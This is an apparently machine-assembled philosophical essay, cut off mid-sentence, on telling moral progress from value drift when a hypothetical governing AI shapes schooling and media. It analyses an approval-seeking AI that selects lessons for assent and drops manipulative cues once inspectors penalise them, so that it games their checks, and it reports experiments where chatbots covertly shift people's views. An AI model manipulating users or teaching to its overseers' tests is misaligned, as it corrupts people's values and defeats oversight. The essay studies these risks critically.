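# Telling moral progress from value drift when a governing AI does the teaching

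## Two changes that look the same from inside

A governing AI is an AI system that runs much of a society's public business and shapes its schooling, its media and the advice its citizens get. Nobody has built one. But people already take moral questions to chatbots, and a system that set the budget and wrote the school curriculum would have far more influence than any chatbot over what the next generation cares about. Moral views would change under it, as they have under every other kind of government. Some of the changes might be *moral progress*, meaning improvements in moral views or practice by whatever standard one assumes. Others might be *value drift*, meaning changes that are no improvement and that people had no good reason to accept. The drift at issue here is toward the AI's own errors, and it is hard to spot because people who have taken on their teacher's mistake no longer think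 it is a mistake.

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed various tests for telling moral progress from value drift. A test here is any criterion one can apply to an actual change, such as who approves of it or whether it survives counter-argument.

### The wild-animal case

In this invented case, a country hands its schools, public broadcasting and most everyday advice to a governing AI. At the time, 15% of adults believe that people should redesign wild ecosystems to end animal suffering, by altering predators so that they no longer need to kill, limiting birth rates so that fewer young animals starve, and removing parasites. The AI agrees with them, and this shows in biology lessons, in documentaries and in its answers when children ask why the fox ate the duckling. It does not ban anything or punish anyone. Thirty years later, 85% of adults hold this view.

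Part of that rise came from adults who changed their minds. The rest came as older people died and were replaced by younger ones who had never held any other view. Both groups say much the same thing, that people used to look at nature and fail to notice what went on in it, but now notice it.

Perhaps they do, since wild animals suffer on an enormous scale and most people before the AI may never have thought about it. Or perhaps the AI has spent thirty years teaching a country its own mistake. It may give suffering too much weight, or it may give no weight to something in wild creatures living their own lives that the holdouts are still trying to put into words. The case is useful because sensible people today disagree about it and nobody can look up the answer.

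The 85% will feel that they have learned whether they learned or drifted, because adopting a moral view usually includes coming to see one's old view as a mistake. What they say about themselves is therefore not evidence for either explanation over the other.

Some evidence suggests that people fail to notice this kind of influence, though on a far smaller scale than thirty years of schooling. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to lower ratings that had started above five and raise those that had started below. They discussed another four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral conversation. With the persuading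 chatbot, low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and both shifts were still there two weeks later. The starting rating determined which way this chatbot pushed, regardless of whether the participant had been right, but participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing and gave no sign of having noticed the influence. The study is small, and its design pushes everyone toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people are asked twice. The control ratings started near the middle and so would not have shown that effect, though Teng and colleagues report further checks that exclude it.

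For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In one cluster of about fifty, users had taken up elaborate conspiracy theories with the chatbot's encouragement. They thanked it with phrases like "you've opened my eyes", and most expressed continued belief, not regret. An outsider can at least check these beliefs, because they are about facts. The same method found no confirmed case of distorted values, but it could only have found users who recognised the harm and told the chatbot so in the same conversation. It would have missed anyone who fully accepted their changed values.

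The 85% can give their reasons, but that doesn't settle much either. According to *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people tend to see an AI that justifies its moral judgements as unbiased and "ethically literate", which can hide its influence on them. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports no statistical difference in influence between advice given with reasons and advice given without them. So someone may be able to recite the argument for a view they adopted because the AI held it.

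### What it would be to be wrong

The 85% can have drifted into error only if there is something for them to be wrong about, and philosophers disagree over what that could be.

If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, a moral error is a false belief, and the question about the 85% is still simply whether people ought to redesign wild ecosystems. Nobody can measure moral facts directly, so a test can only look for signs that usually go with being right.

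Many who doubt that there are such facts hold that people should value whatever they themselves would value after ideal reflection, which includes having full information, consistent commitments and a vivid grasp of what is at stake. On this view, people are mistaken when their current values differ from the ones they would reach that way. The question is then whether the people of thirty years ago, reflecting well, would have reached the view that the 85% hold now.

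That is still a real question, but the answer depends on what counts as reflecting well. Suppose that nearly everyone who spends a month in a simulation of a starving fawn's life comes to favour redesign. Does ideal reflection include that month? One could call it vivid acquaintance with the facts, or conditioning. Most people who have spent the month will call it acquaintance, and they would do so whichever it was. Equally respectable ways of reflecting may also lead the same person to different conclusions. If so, whether the 85% drifted has no single answer, because it depends on which way of reflecting is used.

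Quasi-realists, who think that moral judgements express attitudes but can still be called true or mistaken, face a related difficulty. They can explain error as instability, so that my view is mistaken if it would not survive changes that improve my outlook. Egan's *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* argues that this explains many ordinary errors but not fundamental ones, which would survive every such improvement. The quasi-realist has to say that I cannot be fundamentally wrong about morality, though other people can. The same asymmetry could easily arise in the wild-animal case. If the AI has taught people both how to weigh suffering and what counts as an improvement in moral outlook, each of the 85% can suspect the holdouts of fundamental error without ever seeing it as possible in their own case.

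Finally, there may be no standard beyond the attitudes people have. *Moral Anti-Realism*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describes two views that deny there are moral facts. A. J. Ayer held that someone who calls stealing wrong expresses disapproval and asserts nothing that could be true or false. Moral error theorists hold that people who make such claims are trying to state truths but systematically fail. If either view is right, the 85% have moved neither closer to moral truth nor further from it.

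We can still ask three questions about the change. The first is whether people changed their attitude because of a false belief about the world, for instance that redesigned forests contain less suffering when they contain more. The second is whose attitudes we should use to judge the change. Pettigrew raises this about single lives in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*: should I decide whether to emigrate by the values I have now, or by the ones I would come to have abroad? He treats a person as a collective of earlier and later selves with different values, so the question also applies to a country with two generations, which is already a collective. The third is whether the change came about by a process that people accept.

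Which of these views is right is in dispute. *Six plausible meta-ethical alternatives*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists six positions on the nature of ethics and leaves open which is correct, which seems the right approach for anyone who has to judge a real change. A test is more useful if its result would be informative under several of these positions.

### The value change problem

Nora Ammann (2023), in *Premise one* and the essays that follow it, bases what she calls the "value change problem" on three premises. The first is that human values are malleable, since people come to care about new things as they grow up, become parents, or set out to appreciate something they do not yet appreciate. The second is that some of these changes are legitimate and some are not, depending on how they came about rather than what they led to. She proposes judging legitimacy by how far the person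 steers the process. The third is that AI systems can affect such changes, increasingly so as they become more capable. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* concludes that work on aligning AI must ensure that AI systems neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change.

Rejecting the first premise does not remove the problem. Perhaps people's ultimate values stay fixed, or ought to, and only their views on how to serve them change. On this description, which may be right, the 85% always cared about suffering and have now worked out what caring requires. But someone still has to judge whether they worked it out correctly or accepted a mistake from the AI.

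The second half of Ammann's conclusion, about forestalling, is easy to overlook. She describes one mechanism, "value collapse", in which people spell out a value as a metric, focus on the metric, and stop noticing whatever it leaves out. A school that watches grade averages gets worse at noticing curiosity. In the wild-animal country, the AI might publish a national index of animal suffering. After some years of basing policy on the index, people could stop noticing anything else about a forest, including the things that might have led them to revise the index. They would be stuck with their values, right or wrong, even though nobody had manipulated them in the usual sense.

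The country also could not avoid the difficulty by telling its AI to leave people's values alone. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that AI systems inevitably influence how preferences form, and points out that institutions already shape some preferences on purpose, through moral education and anti-smoking campaigns. Which influence is acceptable remains an open question. An AI that runs the schools will teach students something about animals even if it never mentions their suffering.

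Whether a change is legitimate and whether it is progress are separate questions. A country might argue its way into an error freely and with everyone paying attention, and a drug in the water supply might make everyone kinder. But Ammann's two-sided demand also applies to tests. If AI can push people into bad changes and also hold them back from good ones, then whoever sorts the changes can make two kinds of mistake. They can accept drift, in which case the AI's error becomes policy and then becomes part of the next syllabus. Or they can reject progress, in which case the country stays at 15% and, if the 85% would have been right, the animals go on suffering for nothing. A council could avoid the first mistake by vetoing every change, or the second by approving every change, but it is hard to keep both error rates low at once.

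### How much a passed test is worth

Let *a* be the probability that a case of progress passes a given test, and *b* the probability that a case of drift passes it. So *b* is the rate at which the test lets drift through, and 1 − *a* the rate at which it turns progress away. If we start by giving the change a probability *p* of being progress, and it passes, Bayes' theorem gives

P(progress | pass) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

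Passing the test multiplies the odds that a change is progress by *a*/*b*, where *a* is the probability that progress passes and *b* is the probability that drift passes. This ratio is the test's *discriminating power*. Passing is evidence of progress only if the ratio is above 1, so we need to know how often drift passes as well as how often progress does.

Suppose progress and drift are equally likely at the outset, and that 90% of cases of progress pass a test. If 80% of cases of drift also pass, the likelihood ratio is 1.125, and a pass raises the probability of progress from 0.5 to about 0.53. If only 10% of cases of drift pass, the ratio is 9, and a pass raises the probability to 0.9. Matching that one strong test would take nineteen independent weak ones, and tests on a population with one teacher are unlikely to be independent. Asking people whether they feel they have learned is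 an even weaker test. If 95% of cases pass under either hypothesis, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.5.

A test that is nearly useless for confirming progress can still be of some use for detecting drift. Progress fails the weak test one time in ten and drift fails it two times in ten, so a failure halves the odds of progress and lowers its probability from 0.5 to about 0.33.

The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who gives the wild-animal change only a 0.2 chance of being progress ends at about 0.69 after the strong test and at 0.22 after the weak one. The even odds are a convenience, and all the pass rates here are made up. A clinic can measure how often its blood test errs by trying it on patients whose condition it knows from other evidence. Nobody has a set of AI-taught moral changes already known to be progress or drift, so one has to estimate *a*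 and *b* by thinking about how a test works and what could make drift pass it.

### Two kinds of teacher

How drift could pass for progress depends a good deal on the teacher. An *honestly mistaken* AI sincerely teaches a moral error that it believes, and doesn't choose its lessons for their power to win assent. An *approval-seeking* AI has training or goals that lead it to choose whatever lessons win assent or pass the test. It doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. It may have no view about wild animals, and it will teach the truth where the truth is popular.

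Training on people's approval is an obvious way to get such a system, and there is some evidence about what people approve of. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Those with "disempowerment potential", where a user risked forming false beliefs or handed the AI value judgements or value-laden decisions, got a thumbs up more often than average. So did conversations in which users showed signs of having actually adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average when there were signs of distorted value judgements or actions, but those signs often included the user's own regret, so users seem to have marked the AI down mainly when they had noticed that something was wrong.

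That does not show that present methods produce approval-seekers. In a separate experiment, the same researchers used a preference model, which scores candidate answers during training, to pick the best of up to 32 responses to prompts designed to draw out disempowering ones. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more responses made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. So the model neither increased nor removed the tendency towards disempowering answers that raw user feedback seems to encourage.

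In the wild-animal country, the two AIs would develop their lessons differently. The honestly mistaken AI teaches redesign because it believes in it, using the arguments that persuaded it, flaws included. Critics can find those flaws, and people abroad may find the same arguments unconvincing. The approval-seeking AI tries many versions of the lesson and keeps those that win lasting agreement. If the country decides to trust only views that people still hold after hearing the critics, this AI will come to favour lessons that keep people convinced even then. It can teach to any test it can learn about, and as it does, *b* rises toward *a*.

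If the teacher is honestly mistaken, a test might pass progress 90% of the time and drift 10% of the time. If the teacher seeks approval, the same test might still pass progress 90% of the time but pass drift 80% of the time. Starting from even odds, a pass would raise the probability of progress to 0.9 with the first teacher but only to 0.53 with the second. Usually people would not know which teacher they had. If they thought the two equally likely, and drift equally common under both, they would have to average the two rates at which drift passes, which gives 45%. Progress would then be twice as likely as drift to pass, and a pass would raise the probability of progress to about 0.67.

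## Change through reasons and change that bypasses them

A natural way to sort moral progress from drift is to ask how people came to change their minds. On this test, a change counts as progress if people weighed the reasons for it and found them good, and as drift if it bypassed their judgement. Most of us already use some version of this test. We think differently of someone who gives up meat after months of arguing with a friend than of someone who gives it up because a stage hypnotist planted the idea, even if both now have the same diet.

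### The case for reasons

The best argument for the test is that people who changed their minds for reasons can change them back if those reasons turn out to be wrong, which matters a good deal when the teacher may be mistaken. Suppose the AI convinces a farmer that people should redesign wild ecosystems. It argues that most wild animals die young and in pain, that pain is bad whoever feels it, and that people could prevent a lot of it. If a biologist later shows that most of those young animals die before they can feel anything, the farmer has less reason to hold the view and can drop it. If the AI had instead put a drug in the water that made everyone pity prey, their pity would not depend on any claim that the biologist's finding could refute.

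People can also apply the test without first agreeing about wild animals. A supporter and an opponent of redesign can watch the same lesson and agree that it frightened the children. They don't need to agree on what moral error is either. If there are moral facts, reasoning is the best way anyone has found to look for them. If people ought to value whatever they would value after ideal reflection, reasoning is a large part of that reflection. Someone who accepts neither view can still prefer that people in a country influence each other through argument rather than manipulation.

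Robert Noggle's survey *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) connects that preference with Kant's idea that respecting people means treating them as agents to reason with, not as devices to operate. Noggle cautions that Kant's picture of a reasoning agent is rather cold, and that a rule built on it might forbid any appeal to feeling.

But the reasons must be what changed the person's mind. As we saw, someone may recite the argument for a view that they hold only because the AI holds it. So we should ask whether the farmer would still have been persuaded if the AI had offered a plainly bad argument in the same confident voice. If so, the good argument made no difference. We need experiments to find out how often good reasons persuade people better than no reasons.

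### Bypassing, trickery and pressure

To use the test, we need to know what counts as bypassing someone's reason. Philosophers have mostly approached this question by studying manipulation, which they usually distinguish from both rational persuasion and coercion. They don't agree on a definition, and whether a governing AI counts as manipulative depends on which of the main proposals we use.

One proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers only influences that never engage deliberation, such as subliminal advertising if it worked as well as people imagine. Hardly anything in ordinary life would count, since people still deliberate when they are flattered or guilt-tripped. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum loosen the idea to hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. But a teenager who nags for a new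 phone hides nothing and still seems manipulative. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would condemn too much. A graphic warning about smoking may tell smokers nothing they didn't know, and an appeal to the Golden Rule asks people to imagine how something would feel, yet neither seems manipulative. We could widen "reason" to include fitting emotions, but then, as Noggle points out, we would have to say which appeals to emotion are acceptable, which is close to the question we started with.

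Another proposal is that manipulation is trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, attention to the wrong thing, or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Iago induces all three in Othello. *Interpersonal Manipulation* says this account avoids the counterexamples that damaged the hidden-influence and bypassing accounts, but rejects it too.

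Philosophers disagree about whose standard determines whether a state is faulty. Claudia Mills says that manipulators offer reasons they know to be bad. Others, including Jason Hanna, use an objective standard, on which the state has to be faulty in fact. Iago is a manipulator by either standard, because the suspicions he plants are false and he knows it, but the choice of standard matters for an AI that is honestly mistaken. By Mills's standard this AI never manipulates anyone, since it believes everything it teaches, so the test catches none of its errors. By the objective standard the AI puts people into faulty states whenever its moral views are wrong. Then nobody can apply the test without first knowing whether people ought to redesign wild ecosystems, which is the question the test was supposed to help answer.

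Some philosophers describe at least some manipulation as pressure short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to stay on good terms with her, without being convinced or deceived. In the wild-animal country, much of the pressure might come from other people. A twelve-year-old says she likes wolves the way they are, and the class goes quiet. The AI didn't arrange that silence, and an inspector who read only its lessons would miss it. Once most people hold a view, the wish to fit in can spread it further, whether or not the arguments that started it were good.

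### Steering one's own change

Ammann judges a change in people's values by how far they steer it themselves, which avoids having to define manipulation. This includes whether they could slow, stop or redirect the change while it was happening. She introduces the criterion with two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep from boredom at a concert, but he suspects that his friend, who loves the music, hears something he doesn't. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves it too. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Since both end up with the same taste, the taste itself can't be what is wrong in Elsa's case.

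Ammann thinks the change in a third case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. A recommender system feeds Finley videos about the joys of jazz until Finley is obsessed. Finley had no earlier sense that jazz was worth the effort, and the system was working to increase its owner's revenue, but Finley's position was never anything like Elsa's.

Most adults in the wild-animal country resemble Finley. Few of them began with a suspicion that forests were full of preventable suffering, and they could have switched off the documentaries. Schoolchildren had less control. The country as a whole also has some control over what the AI teaches. Voters could have told it to stop teaching redesign when 15% of adults favoured the idea. They can still do so when 85% favour it, but they see no reason to. The criterion is difficult to interpret here because we would expect the same result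 whether the country had learned something or drifted.

The criterion also rules out some good changes. A person might reasonably begin a change that they can't stop halfway, if they would approve of it both before and after. The criterion would also forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, but Ammann would rather lose such gains than give up the protection. She is willing to lower *a*, the rate at which progress passes, in order to lower *b*, the rate at which drift passes. It is less clear how far *b* falls, since people can direct their own changes carefully and still end up mistaken. Ammann doesn't claim otherwise, and she presents her account as a starting point that still needs to be tried out on parenting and education.

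### True statements and sound arguments

Even if a country rules out drugs, threats, lies and hidden messages, its AI could still manipulate people by saying only true things. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about recent plane crashes. The crashes are real, but they lead you to infer, falsely, that your flight is dangerous. The paper characterises manipulation by four criteria, none of which depends on whether the statements are true: whether a system gains from influencing someone, whether it reliably acts on that incentive, whether the person is unaware of the influence, and whether the influence does harm.

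Requiring good reasoning as well as true statements would handle the case of the plane passenger, who was bad at statistics. A listener who reasoned well about the crashes would have boarded. Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that this requirement still isn't enough. He examines the view that manipulators must either bypass or subvert their target's rational capacities, and looks for counterexamples to each way of understanding it.

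In one of Gorin's cases, a politician who privately doubts the existence of God quotes Scripture to religious voters. He doesn't bypass their reason, because the plan works only if they infer from the quotations that he is one of them, but he may subvert it by exploiting a false belief. In another of Gorin's cases, there is no false belief to exploit. I plan to tell you an outrageous lie in two months, and I prepare for it by giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily check. Then I have to leave the country and never tell the lie. You heard only good reasons and believed what they supported, but if you later read my diary, you would still reasonably conclude that I had been manipulating you.

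Another example is Gorin's presidential candidate, who cares only about global warming. She adopts whatever other policies the voters like, argues well for them, wins, and starts cutting emissions in ways that most of her voters oppose. Even if the popular policies were correct, and the voters therefore did what they had good reason to do, for those reasons, she manipulated them into it. Gorin explains that manipulators care about whether a reason persuades people, not whether it justifies anything, so they will use good reasons when those persuade best.

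For the purpose of telling progress from drift, the wrong in these cases seems to lie in the hidden plan, and the arguments themselves seem to have done the listener no harm. The advice you took during those two months was still good. But the cases make sound lessons weaker evidence of an honest teacher, because we would expect years of sound arguments from an honest AI and also from one that had worked out that sound arguments earn trust.

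A teacher can also manipulate through the choice of which true things to say. Every teacher has to leave things out, but that doesn't excuse every choice of what to leave out. Some defenders of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, have argued that since some presentation is unavoidable, choosing one deliberately can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who is bound to bump into somebody, and who chooses to bump a rival for the same job out of the doors just as they close.

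An AI can change people's views a lot just by selecting which true considerations they hear, even if they reason faultlessly. Suppose there are a hundred true considerations about redesigning ecosystems, fifty on each side, all independent and equally strong. Each one in favour multiplies the odds that redesign is right by 1.2, and each one against divides them by 1.2. Someone who hears all hundred ends up with the odds they started with. Someone who hears twenty in favour and five against, and doesn't know how the AI picked them, multiplies the odds by 1.2¹⁵, or about 15. If they started undecided, they are now 94% sure that redesign is right.

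A listener who knew how the AI chose which arguments to present could correct for the selection. But it is hard to say what a fair selection would be. An honest teacher leaves out arguments it thinks are confused, as biology teachers leave out creationism, and it does so even when it is wrong about them. Perhaps it should at least include whatever its pupils would have thought relevant, but a teacher of eight-year-olds strongly influences what they think is relevant.

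### Films, novels and meetings

Much of what people now regard as moral progress came about partly through influences other than argument. Many readers of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* already knew that enslaved people suffered, but the novel made that suffering matter more to them. Someone who has opposed asylum for years may change their mind after an afternoon with one refugee family, without hearing anything the newspapers hadn't already reported. A strict rule against bypassing reason would have to treat both changes as suspect.

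The usual defence is that such experiences help people appreciate reasons they had only acknowledged before. That is plausible about the novel, and I doubt anyone would want a test that rejected it. But people can defend any vivid experience this way, including the simulated month of a fawn's life. Viewers of a film about a starving fawn will say it opened their eyes, and so will viewers of a film about wolves raising their pups. Deciding which film corrected its viewers' judgement and which distorted it requires knowing how much the fawn's suffering and the wolves' way of life matter, and the country disagrees about that.

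An easier question is whether viewers were also free to have the other experience, and whether the AI helped them have it. If a broadcaster shows the fawn every week for thirty years and never shows the wolves, people on both sides can recognise the imbalance. But this test catches only gross imbalance. Somebody still has to decide which films are counterparts, and footage of a fawn dying slowly may have no counterpart that lasts as long or is as hard to forget.

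### Teaching children before they can reason

The examples so far have mostly concerned adults, but much of the change in the wild-animal country came from children who never held any other view. They raise a difficulty that R. S. Peters called the paradox of moral education in his 1963 essay *Reason and Habit*. Moral education aims to produce people who can think for themselves about how to live, but children need settled habits long before they can assess the reasons for them. A three-year-old stops hitting his brother because his mother says no and looks cross, and he shares because it pleases her. If she waited until he could follow an argument, he would keep hitting his brother and pick up his values from somewhere else in the meantime.

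A rule against ever bypassing reason therefore forbids every upbringing. A weaker rule might forbid early influence only when it amounts to indoctrination. Philosophers of education have tried to define indoctrination by the teacher's method or intention, the content taught, or the outcome in the pupil.

Indoctrination can be defined by its methods, such as drilling, punishing questions and concealing alternatives. The AI in the example bans nothing and answers whatever children ask, so its teaching largely wouldn't count. John White instead defines indoctrination by the intention to make a child believe something in such a way that nothing will shake the belief. An honestly mistaken AI needn't have that intention. It may be quite sure that no good objection exists and still sincerely hope that its pupils would change their minds if they met one.

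On a content-based definition, indoctrination is teaching something as known when nobody knows it. In the first year of the AI's schools, the view that ecosystems should be redesigned clearly fits this definition, because most adults reject it and can argue against it. By the thirtieth year, few people dispute it. If people judge whether a view is known by how controversial it is, their objection to the teaching will weaken as more people come to accept the view.

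The outcome account seems to me the most useful here. On this account, people are indoctrinated if they hold a belief without regard to the evidence, whatever their teachers did or intended. The three-year-old who is taught that hitting is wrong need not count as indoctrinated, because the child can grow up to ask why and find that there is an answer. Applying the account requires someone who can tell which objections are good and put them to the pupils.

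Michael Hand's *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018) offers a way to resolve the paradox. He proposes that schools teach a moral standard as settled only if it has a sound justification, and treat the rest as open questions. He thinks a basic core of standards has such a justification, including rules against killing, stealing and lying and requirements to keep promises and help people in need. The justification is that human beings have limited sympathy for one another and limited resources, and can't live together unless they generally follow such standards. So a teacher may train small children to follow these standards, and explain the justification when the children can understand it.

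By this standard, redesigning ecosystems looks like an open question. Hand's argument is about the conditions under which people can live together, and it doesn't obviously apply to foxes and ducklings. A school that followed him would have presented both sides.

But someone has to decide which standards have a sound justification, and in this country the AI decides. An honestly mistaken AI could follow Hand's rule carefully and still teach redesign as settled. The rule works much better among teachers who disagree with one another, because the others will soon challenge a standard that only one of them finds compelling. The country could give the decision to a panel of citizens. That would help in the first year, but it would help less by the thirtieth, when many of the panel's members will have gone to the AI's schools.

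### Counting manipulative cues

Researchers have begun trying to measure the line between persuasion and manipulation in AI systems. In the largest attempt considered here, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The paper defines rational persuasion as influence that has transparent goals, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens someone's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

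To count this, they looked for eight cues in the AI's replies: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around a person, casting doubt on that person's own perceptions, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency.

In the public policy experiments, each participant first marked a position between 0 and 100 on a proposal, such as letting local police use live facial recognition in public. About two thirds then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them in one direction. The model also had instructions to use manipulative cues with half of these participants, and not to deceive the rest or make things up. The remaining third read a set of cards arguing for one side. Participants then marked their position again and could sign a petition and donate part of their payment.

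The model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a goal. Among people who started on the opposite side from the one they heard, 46% of those who talked to the goal-only model switched, compared with 31% of those who read cards. The odds of switching were 1.83 times as high with the goal-only model as with the cards, and 2.10 times as high with the model told to manipulate, but Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions. People who talked to either version were also more likely than card readers to sign a petition, though not detectably more likely to donate.

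Results on the other topics complicate this finding. When participants chose between a safe and a risky investment fund, the model was even more effective, and instructions to manipulate did help it strengthen preferences that people already had. With health supplements, the instructions made the model better at getting people to switch. Without the instructions, it did no better than the cards, and in one respect worse. The health cards were written as reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive, so they were harder to outperform.

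Particular cues weren't consistently associated with success either. People tended to change their minds less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may, for instance, have appealed to guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

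The policy result is a problem for anyone hoping to tell learning from manipulation. More than nine in ten replies in the goal-only conversations contained no cues, yet those conversations moved people about as much as the others did. People may have been moved by good arguments or by hearing only one side. The experiment can't separate these explanations because everyone in it, including the card readers, got one-sided material. Participants didn't seem to mind this much. They gave the goal-only chatbot an average of 3.7 out of 5 for providing a balanced and objective perspective on the policy.

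The counting is also a problem. Another language model did it, and although that model agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, it agreed with lay raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. Experts who looked at some of the difficult examples agreed only slightly with the model (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and no more than chance with the lay raters. This disagreement is unsurprising, since philosophers also disagree about where manipulation begins.

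The study provides less evidence about values. Akbulut and colleagues measured opinions on policies, invented funds and invented supplements immediately after a single conversation. Opinions on facial recognition involve values, since people have to weigh safety against privacy, but someone could change their opinion after learning a fact about wrongful arrests without changing their values. The participants also had parents, colleagues and journalists whom the chatbot hadn't taught, while children in the wild-animal country increasingly lack such people.

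### Inspecting the lessons

Suppose the country appoints inspectors to go through thirty years of the AI's lessons and judge whether the change came through reasons.

Whether the AI was right or honestly mistaken, the inspectors will find arguments, facts, films and patient answers to children's questions, with few or none of the eight cues, because an honest teacher teaches its errors the same way it teaches its truths. A pass is therefore about as likely for drift as for progress, so the inspectors learn almost nothing from it about which one occurred. They could do better by checking whether the arguments were good, but that is a different and harder job, and inspectors who went to the AI's schools would have learned their standards for a good argument there.

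Inspectors will find more signs of manipulation in the lessons of an approval-seeking AI, at least at first. Noggle describes an algorithm that tries out variations on a platform and keeps those that increase some behaviour. It could end up doing things we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be intended. Michael Klenk thinks it doesn't, because he defines manipulators as people who don't care whether their methods reveal reasons to anyone, which describes an approval-seeking AI well. If frightening children raises approval, the AI will give frightening lessons, and the inspectors will notice.

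Once they start penalising appeals to fear, however, the AI will drop them and look for something else that works, such as a better choice of true stories. On the policy questions in the DeepMind study, the model lost little persuasiveness when it used fewer cues. A far more persuasive AI that could choose freely among sound arguments might lose none.

So the inspection is better evidence about the teacher than about the lesson. Suppose the two kinds of teacher are equally likely, and 60% of the changes an honest AI brings about are progress, compared with 30% of an approval-seeking AI's. Suppose also that the honest AI passes inspection 90% of the time and the approval-seeking one 60% of the time, whatever they are teaching. Before the inspection, the probability of progress is 45%. A pass raises it to 48% and a failure lowers it to 36%. These numbers are invented, but a pass will have only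 a small effect whenever the teacher's methods don't depend on whether it is right.

Some people will want the inspection anyway, because they care about legitimacy for its own sake. If a teacher frightens one child into a true belief and gives another an argument for it, only the first child has grounds for complaint. But even the three-point gain in the probability of progress is temporary. Once the approval-seeking AI has learned what the inspectors look for and also passes 90% of the time, a pass leaves that probability at 45%.

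## Approval by the people who changed, before and after

The country could ask the people who took the lessons whether they approve of how their values changed, instead of inspecting the lessons. Most of us think people have an authority over their own values that no inspector has. If a woman gives up hunting at forty and is still glad of it at sixty, it would be presumptuous to tell her she was better off before.

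A person's gladness that her values changed can't be enough to show moral progress, since people who have taken on the AI's mistake are glad too. But those who want the changed person to be the judge usually ask for more. Some also consult the person's views from before the change, and others ask what the person thinks of how it happened.

### Asking twice

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares two rules for judging a nudge. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein count a nudge as legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgement afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have altered that judgement, and would require people to approve of it both before and after.

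To see how these rules work, suppose an AI can either leave someone alone or teach them a moral lesson that will change their values. Here is how the person might score each option out of 10 under their old and new values.

| | By the old values | By the new values |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 5 | 2 |
| Teach them | 0 | 10 |

The later self approves of the teaching and the earlier self objects. Paul and Sunstein's rule therefore accepts it and Pettigrew's rejects it. (The 2 could be any number below 10.)

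Suppose a slaveholder learns that slavery is wrong. By his old values, he has lost his workforce and his neighbours' respect and gained nothing. By his new values, the lesson stopped him from doing something monstrous for the rest of his life. Now suppose the AI teaches a free woman to love servitude. By her old values, she has lost her independence for nothing. By her new values, she is glad to have a master and can't imagine how she put up with making her own decisions.

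The same four numbers fit both stories. If we require approval only afterwards, both lessons pass. If we require it beforehand, or at both times, both fail. We can tell the two apart only because we already know that slavery is wrong, and nobody has comparable knowledge about redesigning wild ecosystems.

Approval afterwards is also flawed because the slaveholder would have approved of whichever option the AI took. If the AI had left him alone, he would have kept his old values and been glad of it, since those values score that outcome at 5 and the alternative at 0.

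The 8-point gain from teaching, as judged by the new values, outweighs the 5-point loss, as judged by the old ones, only if the two selves use the same scale. Converts are often enthusiastic, and an AI that needed high scores could teach people values that make them enthusiastic.

### A model of values that an AI can alter

The table covers only one person, one lesson and two moments. Carroll and colleagues consider an AI that acts many times, and ask what it should aim for when any of its actions might change what people want.

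Engineers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward function that scores what happens. The AI looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, one *R*<sub>θ</sub> for each "cognitive state" θ the person could be in. A cognitive state includes the person's preferences and anything else that affects how they would score an action, such as beliefs and moods. The AI's actions can now change θ as well as the world. Each *R*<sub>θ</sub> can score any action, including one the AI takes while the person is in a different state, so the model can represent someone who doesn't want a treatment even if they would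 come to enjoy it.

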